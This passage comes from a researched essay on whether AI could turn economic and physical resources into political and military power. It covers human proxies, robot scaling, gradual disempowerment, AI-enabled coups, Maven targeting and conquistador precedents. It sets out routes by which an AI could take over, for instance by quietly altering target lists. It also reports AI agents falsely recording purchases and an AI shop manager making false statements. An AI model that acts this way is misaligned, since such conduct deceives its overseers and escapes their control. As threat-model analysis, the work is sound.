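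AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), though the people with AI got slightly further at almost every stage. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI models often suggested the wrong materials, and a novice can't easily tell when that happens.

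So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the lower rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Models have also improved a lot since the summer of 2025.

The AI in the trial only answered questions, and 40% of the people with access to it never showed it a picture of their work. An AI directing the work could watch through a camera and give instructions all day. Luisa Rodriguez describes Kokotajlo's scenario in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Nobody has tested anything like that. An AI with money could also hire trained technicians, who need much less help but are more likely to realise what they are making.

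### Running a business

A company can own property, employ staff and sign contracts that last for years, so an AI that controlled one wouldn't have to recruit every helper separately. The AI would need starting money, a legal owner and enough competence to keep the company going.

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has tried this with a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. According to Blooloop, the startup signed a three-year lease and handed the space to an AI agent named Luna, which chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

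In August Luna decided to fire a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (OECD, 2026) describes earlier problems, including false statements about the shop and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that by September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

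Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, is much happier with the company's vending machines and doubts that humans could run them much better. But he admits that agents struggle to do many things at once. When about 25 journalists at *Fortune* placed orders with one agent, it recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then rushed to order everything the night before the deadline. But it was harder to fool than one might expect, and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper.

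An AI can evidently do the ordinary work of an employer, though not yet very well, and newer models will presumably do it better. But Andon Labs was the tenant, the employer and the source of the money throughout, and it could have closed the shop at any time. An AI setting up its own secret company would need a person to fill those roles, and that person could defect. It would also have to pay rent, wages and taxes on time, and if it managed its accounts the way Luna ran the shop, the company would probably go bankrupt before anyone discovered its purpose.

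### Taking over machines that already exist

Machines have an advantage over human proxies because they don't refuse orders or call the police. An AI could gain control of machines by hacking them, or their owners could put it in charge.

The machines now in use limit what this route could achieve. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them robot vacuum cleaners. Factories also made 570,000 robotic arms, mainly for electronics and car plants, where each arm works only on the parts that reach it, and just 16,000 humanoid robots, most of which can't yet do much useful work. The 16 million drones made that year are a more serious concern, as are vehicles and power stations controlled by software.

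Owners of a hijacked machine can disconnect it from the network, work it by hand or cut its power. Even a machine they can't reach will soon need fuel, a charged battery or a spare part. Hijacked equipment is therefore better suited to one sudden attack than to holding territory for years. Taking back control is harder if people have come to depend on the AI that runs the equipment. A port that has dismissed its crane operators and planners can't simply switch back to manual control, so disconnecting the AI would close the port.

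### Building new robots

An AI with its own robots would need fewer proxies. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Binder's reason is that those jobs already include real-time control and spatial reasoning. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, from handling radioactive material to surgery, which suggests that the main thing robots have lacked is a good enough controller.

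In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how useful today's robot bodies would be with better software. Cotra suspects that software is the main obstacle. Lee disagrees, because human hands have far better touch and control than robot hands, and human bodies can work for decades. He argues that a robot can't replace a worker if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. He also recalls a delivery robot that seemed to work well six years ago and still hasn't spread everywhere.

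Even robots that could do any manual job would take years to build in large numbers. Denain and Rivière imagine that such robots arrive at the end of 2027 and that demand for them is practically unlimited. The table gives their estimates of annual production.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable rate by end of 2030 | Plausible higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
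| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

They put little trust in the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because the starting numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Building new factories would take at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West, although converting a car plant can be quicker. The scarcest parts are the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world output of these gears would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other products used them.

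Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a far higher estimate, that the world could make a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing industry, mainly car plants. That would take about 16 doublings from the 2025 level, or one roughly every four months. Todd reasons from the amount of material car plants already process. Denain and Rivière instead count the parts that go into each robot, which is a better guide to the first few years. Their forecast may still be too low for a world with very advanced AI, because they assume ordinary human managers run everything, and they leave out robots that help build more robots.

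Binder tries to estimate that second effect using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today there is little point in building many more factories, since there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could also make their own workers, they could put nearly all their output into growing. Binder calculates that such an economy would double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half. These figures assume the economy is already fully automated. Growth would be slower before then, and he expects the first doubling of total production to take several years.

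Robots are therefore a slower source of power than software. A year-long explosion in AI research would end before most new Western robot factories had opened. A large build-up would also be hard to hide, as *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concedes, because the robotic economy it envisages would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. But secrecy might be unnecessary if governments and companies were building the robots for their own reasons.

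### What AI needs from people

While AI tries to gain physical power, its survival depends on people who run the power stations, replace broken cooling systems and make the chips. In a post from January 2026, Cotra asks when this dependence will end. She defines a *self-sufficient* AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to keep the electricity on and the buildings standing. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations.

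Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks the number will stay high because many small jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be in Chile. Some of the necessary knowledge also isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

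Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Part of the gap comes from Cotra taking seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI would invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, instead of relying on ordinary robots. Lee accepts that a sufficiently smart AI might find something of the kind, but he thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so there is hardly any evidence to settle this.

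AI could need human workers without being at their mercy. Governments can rule the millions of workers they need, and Cotra thinks AI could control the world while people kept doing essential physical jobs. How hard that would be depends heavily on how many people AI needed. Controlling tens of millions of workers in every country would take something like a world government. If AI needed only a few thousand people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough.

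### Destruction and survival

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its authors started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove themselves wrong. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

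The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease, though even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would try to protect themselves. Deliberate heating could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but that would take a huge industrial effort, hidden from international monitoring.

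In every scenario, AI would need to aim for human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people without being detected, and keep working without human maintainers. The last requirement is a serious obstacle to a fast attack. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND study's warning that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop working before everyone was dead.

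This is good evidence that extinction is difficult, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could take control. Extinction means killing the last survivors, but an AI could rule without killing them, and it would even have a reason to keep people alive and working. According to the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, an AI that first took control and kept it could get rid of people later, after it had built everything it needed to replace them.

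The study also does not rule out catastrophes short of extinction. A nuclear war could kill huge numbers of people and destroy much of the industry that humans and AI depend on. An AI that valued its own future would avoid this, at least until it was self-sufficient. But a person who used AI as a weapon might not care, and neither might an AI whose goals didn't require it to survive. An AI that could credibly threaten such a disaster might also get what it wanted without causing one.

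### An economy that AI already runs

If people had already put AI in charge of most factories, vehicles and supply chains, it would order materials, move goods and direct workers as part of its normal job, and would have little need for secret headquarters or hired accomplices. Cotra describes a late stage at which AI is better than people at every physical task and every country relies on a fully automated military. The premise that AI could gain physical power is practically true by definition at that stage, because people have already given AI that power. She thinks taking over would then be trivial for AI systems that wanted to.

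Economically transformative AI might do most of the world's paid work by value and still leave the physical jobs to people. If AI did all the office work at a haulage company, it would plan the routes and pay the drivers, but people would still drive the trucks. Millions of people might take daily instructions from software in this way, which would give it far more people to act on its behalf than any hiring website offers. But they would be used to following ordinary instructions. A driver might follow an instruction to take a strange detour but would probably refuse one to ram a police station.

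Physical automation may also leave gaps. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest. Binder regards such gaps as a mild limit on growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. In a conflict, the gap would be much more serious for the AI, because the people who did the remaining 5% of tasks could stop the other 95%. But they would have to act together, and they might have to shut down their own food and electricity supplies.

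The physical power AI has when it becomes dangerous therefore depends on the order of events. On the slow route through the economy, people would probably have built and connected the robots before any conflict began. On the rapid route, AI could be superhuman at research and strategy while the world still had few useful robots. For perhaps a few years it would have to work mainly through human proxies and existing machines, and people would have their best chance of containing it. But firms would have a strong incentive to deploy robots quickly, which would shorten that period. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee would pay for itself in six weeks.

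## Whether control of economic resources becomes political and military power

A company that bought such a robot would own it, and the AI operating it would own nothing. The AI might run all the company's warehouses, set its prices and pay its suppliers, but the profits would still go to the shareholders. If they decided to switch the AI off, the courts and the police would support them.

The seventh bridging premise is that control of economic resources becomes political and military power. This is less obvious than it sounds, because "control" can mean doing the work, receiving the income, owning the assets or commanding force, and automation by itself gives AI only the first of these.

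### Work, income, ownership and force

| Kind of control | Who has it now | How AI could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | People, and increasingly AI | Employers automate jobs |
| Receiving the income | Workers, owners and governments | Legislatures let AI keep what it earns, or owners stop checking what it spends |
| Owning the assets | People, companies and states | Courts recognise AI as an owner, or a human proxy holds the title for it |
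| Commanding force | States | Soldiers or armed machines take orders from AI |

AI could get some of this control without any change in the law. A finance manager who can move a company's money has practical control of it without owning it. An AI whose spending nobody checked would be in the same position. But once the owners notice a problem, they can end this control by asking the bank to freeze the account.

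Legal ownership is safer, but it still depends on judges and police being willing to enforce it. Income and property therefore matter for a takeover mainly if AI can use them to get people or machines to fight for it, or at least not to fight against it.

### Rich but weak

States also have difficulty turning wealth into power. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) argues that the usual measures of a country's strength, such as population and GDP, are misleading because they ignore what the country owes and uses up. He proposes subtracting these liabilities from its assets. A poor country with a billion people may produce a great deal, but it needs most of that to feed, house and police them, and has little left for a war.

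As a rough substitute for the full calculation, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person. In 1870, for example, China's GDP was about $190 billion and Britain's about $100 billion (in 1990 dollars, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates), so GDP alone makes China look nearly twice as strong. But GDP per person was about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain, so Beckley's measure gives Britain a score about three times China's. This fits the history much better, since Britain had by then beaten China in two wars.

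The same subtraction applies to a population of AIs. If they earned $1 trillion a year and running them cost $900 billion in electricity, chips and repairs, they would have $100 billion to spend on a conflict, a tenth of their output. Beckley's shortcut would be a poor guide here because it accounts only for the cost of supporting people. If AI raised a country's output tenfold and the population stayed the same, the country's score would rise a hundredfold, no matter how much of the new output went into running the AI.

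A surplus is not enough either. Kuwait was very rich in 1990, with large investments abroad, but Iraq's army overran it in about two days. The wealth still helped, because the exiled government could draw on the foreign investments, and a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out seven months later. But this worked only because other states had armies and still recognised the exiled government as the owner of the money. An AI that lost its servers could hardly expect other states to fight for it or to recognise it as the owner of its wealth.

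Governments have also taken property from the wealthy within their own borders. The Knights Templar had castles and soldiers as well as money, yet Philip IV of France had them arrested throughout his kingdom on a single day in 1307. In 1972 Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asian minority, who owned much of the country's business, 90 days to leave. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when police arrested him in 2003, and the state soon took over the core of his oil company. An AI that openly owned a fortune would be an easier target than any of them, because it would probably have fewer sympathisers.

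Such seizures can do great economic damage, though. Uganda's economy collapsed after Amin expelled the people who ran its shops and factories. A government that cancelled an AI's legal title to a power grid might still need the AI to run the grid, so doing indispensable work might protect an AI more than owning property would.

Money can also buy political influence without force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. The industry won favourable rules but never gained military power, and governments eventually turned against it.

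### A company that acquired an army

The English East India Company went further and acquired income, land and an army. It began in 1600 with a royal charter that gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters allowed it to hold territory, raise troops and make war, but it remained mainly a trading company for a century and a half. When it attacked the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost badly, and had to pay compensation and beg the emperor's pardon.

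By the 1750s the Mughal Empire had broken up into rival states. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the East India Company's roughly 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, beat a Bengali army of perhaps 50,000. They won largely because Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengali army, had agreed beforehand to hold his troops back. Powerful Bengali bankers had joined the plot. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used the money to pay soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax, and by the early 1800s its army had around 200,000 men, nearly all of them Indian.

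The East India Company already had money and a charter when it lost in the 1680s. By 1757, its opponents had become divided, and some were willing to deal with it. It also had a powerful state behind it, and its London headquarters were months away by sea, so its agents in India could start wars without approval. An AI looking for allies among rival governments might find similar opportunities. But it would start without a charter, and no state would send a navy to help it unless that state saw it as an asset.

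The British state also took back the Company's power. Parliament began to supervise the Company in 1773, after the Company nearly went bankrupt and asked for a loan. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the following year the Crown took over its territory and troops. The Company depended on soldiers who could change sides, a weakness that an organisation with robot soldiers might not have.

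### States that no longer need their people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how AI could gain power without fighting for it or even wanting it. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, firms would have much less reason to make things for people who had lived on wages.

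Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and the police. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues trace many political rights to this need. A state that wants productive workers has to educate them, and one that wants willing soldiers has to offer them something in return. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, so he has to avoid harming too many of their relatives.

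A government funded by taxes on AI companies that used AI to police the streets would have far fewer such constraints. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with *rentier states*, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and can use it to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Such a government might also detect a protest movement early enough to break it up. In the legal system, AI might write and interpret laws too complicated for people to use without its help.

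Competition pushes countries as well as companies to hand control to AI, since a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and defence may fall behind its rivals. The state could tax AI and share out the money to make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue.

People could lose control even while getting richer. Suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest all their profits, so their holdings grow by 50% a year. People spend some of their profits, so their holdings grow by 30%. AI would then control half of all wealth after about 32 years, when people would be more than 4,000 times as rich as at the start. The growth rates are invented. The example depends on AI being able to keep money and reinvest it for itself, which the law doesn't currently allow.

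The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly, because they do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them. Voting evidently protects people the state doesn't need. However, pensioners have working children, and their right to vote dates from a time when the state needed nearly everyone. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy while hardly needing its people.

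### Who would end up with the power

Davidson doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In rough notes on the paper, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that wages would disappear, but argues that the income would go to the people who owned the AI and other capital. Even if AIs earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

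On this view, a few people are likely to end up with extraordinary power. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would lose control if their AI was loyal. With only a few dozen of them, they could probably reach an agreement, and they would have honest AI advisers to warn them of the danger. He guesses that humanity as a whole losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

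He also sees no competitive reason for AI to own property. An owner can compete just as well, he says, by letting AI make as much money as possible with no oversight. This is a good answer on legal ownership, but such an owner would give the AI a lot of practical control. That may not matter if the AI is loyal. Davidson thinks handing decisions to a loyal and more competent AI could be very good.

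Davidson tries to construct the most plausible version of the paper's scenario. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. People gradually come to accept AI systems that spend some resources on aims of their own, and they choose AI that tells them this is fine. Those who object use AI less, so they fall behind and have less influence each year. Davidson thinks this might be plausible but isn't convinced. He adds that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond.

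Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would put up with this for so long, and criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as spectators. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's threatened workers include many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or their independence because of it. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different political systems. The European Union might cushion job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese government could control both the technology and what people say about it.

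These objections make a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely. But the Luddites lost, after the British government sent thousands of troops against them, and Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so workers lose this leverage as AI takes over their jobs. Resistance would have the best chance early on, when job losses were already visible but governments and companies still needed people.

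### Seizing power without soldiers

Someone could also use automation to take power suddenly, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed the cooperation of other people, who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need that cooperation.

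Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might insist that military AI obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its models to serve him, and the army might then buy those models without knowing about their hidden loyalty. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. The plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

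Chan and colleagues likewise warn that automating key state functions could reduce the human support that someone needs to seize or consolidate power, though they expect this only in the longer run. Gaining power this way doesn't necessarily require much wealth, since a president who already commands the armed forces could do it without first acquiring income or property.

In these scenarios people would hold the power, at least at first. AI that made such a coup possible on a world scale would still be strategically decisive. But if a ruler replaced his guards with AI and it turned out to be disloyal, he would have no human guards to use against it, and it would already control the forces it needed.

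In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" suddenly appeared, with 50 million inhabitants all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He lists two separate dangers: the country might try to dominate the world itself, or a dictator or a company that had built it might use it to do so. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over if it chose to, partly because people already do many things for others they have never met, and could do the same for an AI.

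Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that military AI should refuse to take part in a coup, and that armies should buy AI from several developers so that one hidden loyalty can't end up in every weapon. These are sensible precautions against human plotters, but an AI that can refuse an illegal order from a president can also refuse a legal one. The more a country relies on its AI to prevent a coup by people, the more it has to trust the AI's judgment about when to use force.

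### What armed forces have delegated so far

Armies still need many people, but AI now does part of the work of choosing targets. The American military uses the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that first used AI in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

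The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria is still secret, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026). In one case, during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim.

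Maven became much more important in 2026. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that American and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

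That is about one target every 86 seconds. The targets may still have been checked properly, because many teams can work at once. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had over an hour per target. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each target, and that a flaw in software that does so much of the work can have outsized effects.

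On the first day, one strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its own findings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

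Bloomberg and Petraeus could both be right. An officer may have approved the strike without enough time, or any particular reason, to question the target on the screen. The officer would then have had formal command, but the software would have strongly influenced what the bombs hit. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, thinks that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

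An AI that wanted to mislead its users could exploit this kind of trust, for example by leaving a target off the list or adding a false one. Using such a system to take over a country would be much harder, because people still fly the aircraft, load the bombs and give the final approval, and many of them would notice if the targets were in Washington. This evidence suggests that the American military has delegated much of the search for targets but still needs human cooperation.

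The war also shows that military superiority can fall far short of political control. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. In July the American commander reportedly told the White House that his forces had few listed targets left. Four months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed.

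## How often technological and economic leads have become decisive

Attackers with better weapons than their opponents have only sometimes gained control of their opponents' country. About 500 Spaniards landed in Mexico in 1519, and little more than two years later they and their local allies had destroyed its most powerful empire. The United States struck thousands of targets in Iran without gaining political control of the country. Estimating from history how often a lead becomes decisive requires judging which of these cases advanced AI would resemble more.

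A *base rate* is the share of past cases in which something happened, and a *reference class* is the set of cases one chooses to count. The base rate here depends heavily on the reference class. No state, company or army has ever ruled the whole world, so the base rate of world domination is zero. The base rate for conquering a single empire is much higher, but that falls short of ruling the world. The rate also depends on whether one counts leads that could have been decisive or only those that somebody used.

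### Leads between states

Britain industrialised first and tried to keep its methods to itself. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1719 and banned the export of textile machinery from the 1770s. These restrictions didn't work for long. Samuel Slater, who had learned his trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Britain lifted the emigration ban in 1824 and the machinery ban in 1843.

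The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 23% of the world's manufactured goods in 1880 and the United States 15%. By 1913 the American share was 32%, and Britain's had fallen to 14%, slightly below Germany's.

The lead still brought Britain enormous power. In the early twentieth century, Britain ruled almost a quarter of the world's people. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that the European powers' technological lead almost gave them a decisive strategic advantage. But most of Britain's subjects lived in places that hadn't industrialised. Britain never came close to ruling France, Germany or the United States, the countries that could copy its machines.

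The American nuclear monopoly was shorter and began much more suddenly. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. The monopoly didn't prevent a Soviet-backed communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or the blockade of West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and aircraft would have had to carry them through Soviet air defences. Another reason is that the Soviet Union had kept fighting after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing several cities might not have made it surrender.

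Some people think the monopoly gave the United States a decisive advantage anyway. A comment in the online discussion *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the American bomb, supported a preventive war. If he was right that such a war could succeed, the monopoly wasn't decisive in practice only because the government was unwilling to use it. An AI might not share that reluctance, so this history would offer little reassurance about AI.

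According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leaders in Bostrom's historical examples of technological races stayed ahead for a few months to a few years. During the Cold War, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable one. The Soviet Union launched a satellite four months before the United States did, and put a person in space 23 days earlier.

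A lead of this length matters more the faster the technology improves. If AI capability doubles once a year, a leader six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. Bostrom therefore thinks the leader could gain a decisive advantage even if the rival's AI had already begun to improve rapidly.

A lead of several decades can win battles. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive, and he uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his example. The American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in only 100 hours of ground fighting. But the coalition stopped there, and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another 12 years.

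### Leads between firms

Companies often dominate a market, but rivals and governments usually limit how long this lasts. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining around 1880. Competitors had reduced its share to roughly two thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. Nokia made about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and agreed to sell its phone business in 2013. The East India Company was a rare exception that gained an army and territory.

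In a guest contribution to Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect the usual pattern. A new technology is most useful when many people use it, so a small group normally earns more by selling it than by keeping it secret. A group that keeps it secret has to out-research everyone else combined. Christiano calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

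By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times more productive. That is still an extraordinary gain, but automated research could provide part of it. The company's government could also tax it, copy its technology or take it over. Kokotajlo replies that the company wouldn't have to fight the government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, using AI to make both more effective, and perhaps some "skullduggery". This changes the relevant comparison from wars between states to cases in which a small group captured a much larger organisation from within.

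### The Spanish conquests

The conquests of Mexico and Peru are the best-known cases of a tiny force defeating a huge one. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that these conquests make it more plausible that a fairly weak AI could take over the world.

Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000 inhabitants and controlled an empire of several million people. Cortés entered the city to see the emperor, took him hostage and tried to rule through him. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and gathered a large alliance there. Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521, and it fell in August.

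In 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. A civil war was just ending and an epidemic had killed many people. Pizarro promised to come in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. He later killed the emperor, made an alliance with some of the Inca generals and captured Cuzco, the capital. The puppet emperor he installed there, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city. The initial victory took about a year, but the Spaniards didn't overcome the last resistance until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

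Technology clearly helped the Spaniards. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel armour, horses or guns, and the Spaniards repeatedly defeated much larger forces. But the same technology wasn't enough for them to hold Tenochtitlan in 1520. By the time Cortés returned, he had far more allies, and smallpox had spread through the region.

Cortés's local allies were probably indispensable. For the final attack, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of whom had joined because they resented Aztec rule. It would be almost as accurate to call the war a rebellion against the Aztecs in which the Spaniards supplied weapons and leadership, and then took control.

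The importance of disease is more controversial. Smallpox killed people on both sides, but it mostly spared the Spaniards, and it threw the Aztec leadership into confusion. Critics, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, told Kokotajlo that he had given disease too little weight. He responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall opinion hasn't changed.

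Kokotajlo's best evidence that a small force can succeed without the help of an epidemic comes from the Indian Ocean. From 1506 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque pursued a plan to seize strategic ports and control the region's trade, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But Afonso took ports, which ships could supply and defend, and didn't try to conquer the empires behind them. Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying that he completed the plan by 1513, because Afonso's attack on Aden failed that year and rival merchants could still use the Red Sea.

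Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' strategic and diplomatic skill mattered alongside their technology. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did. The Spaniards had experience of conquest from the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Their opponents had no such experience and often misjudged them.

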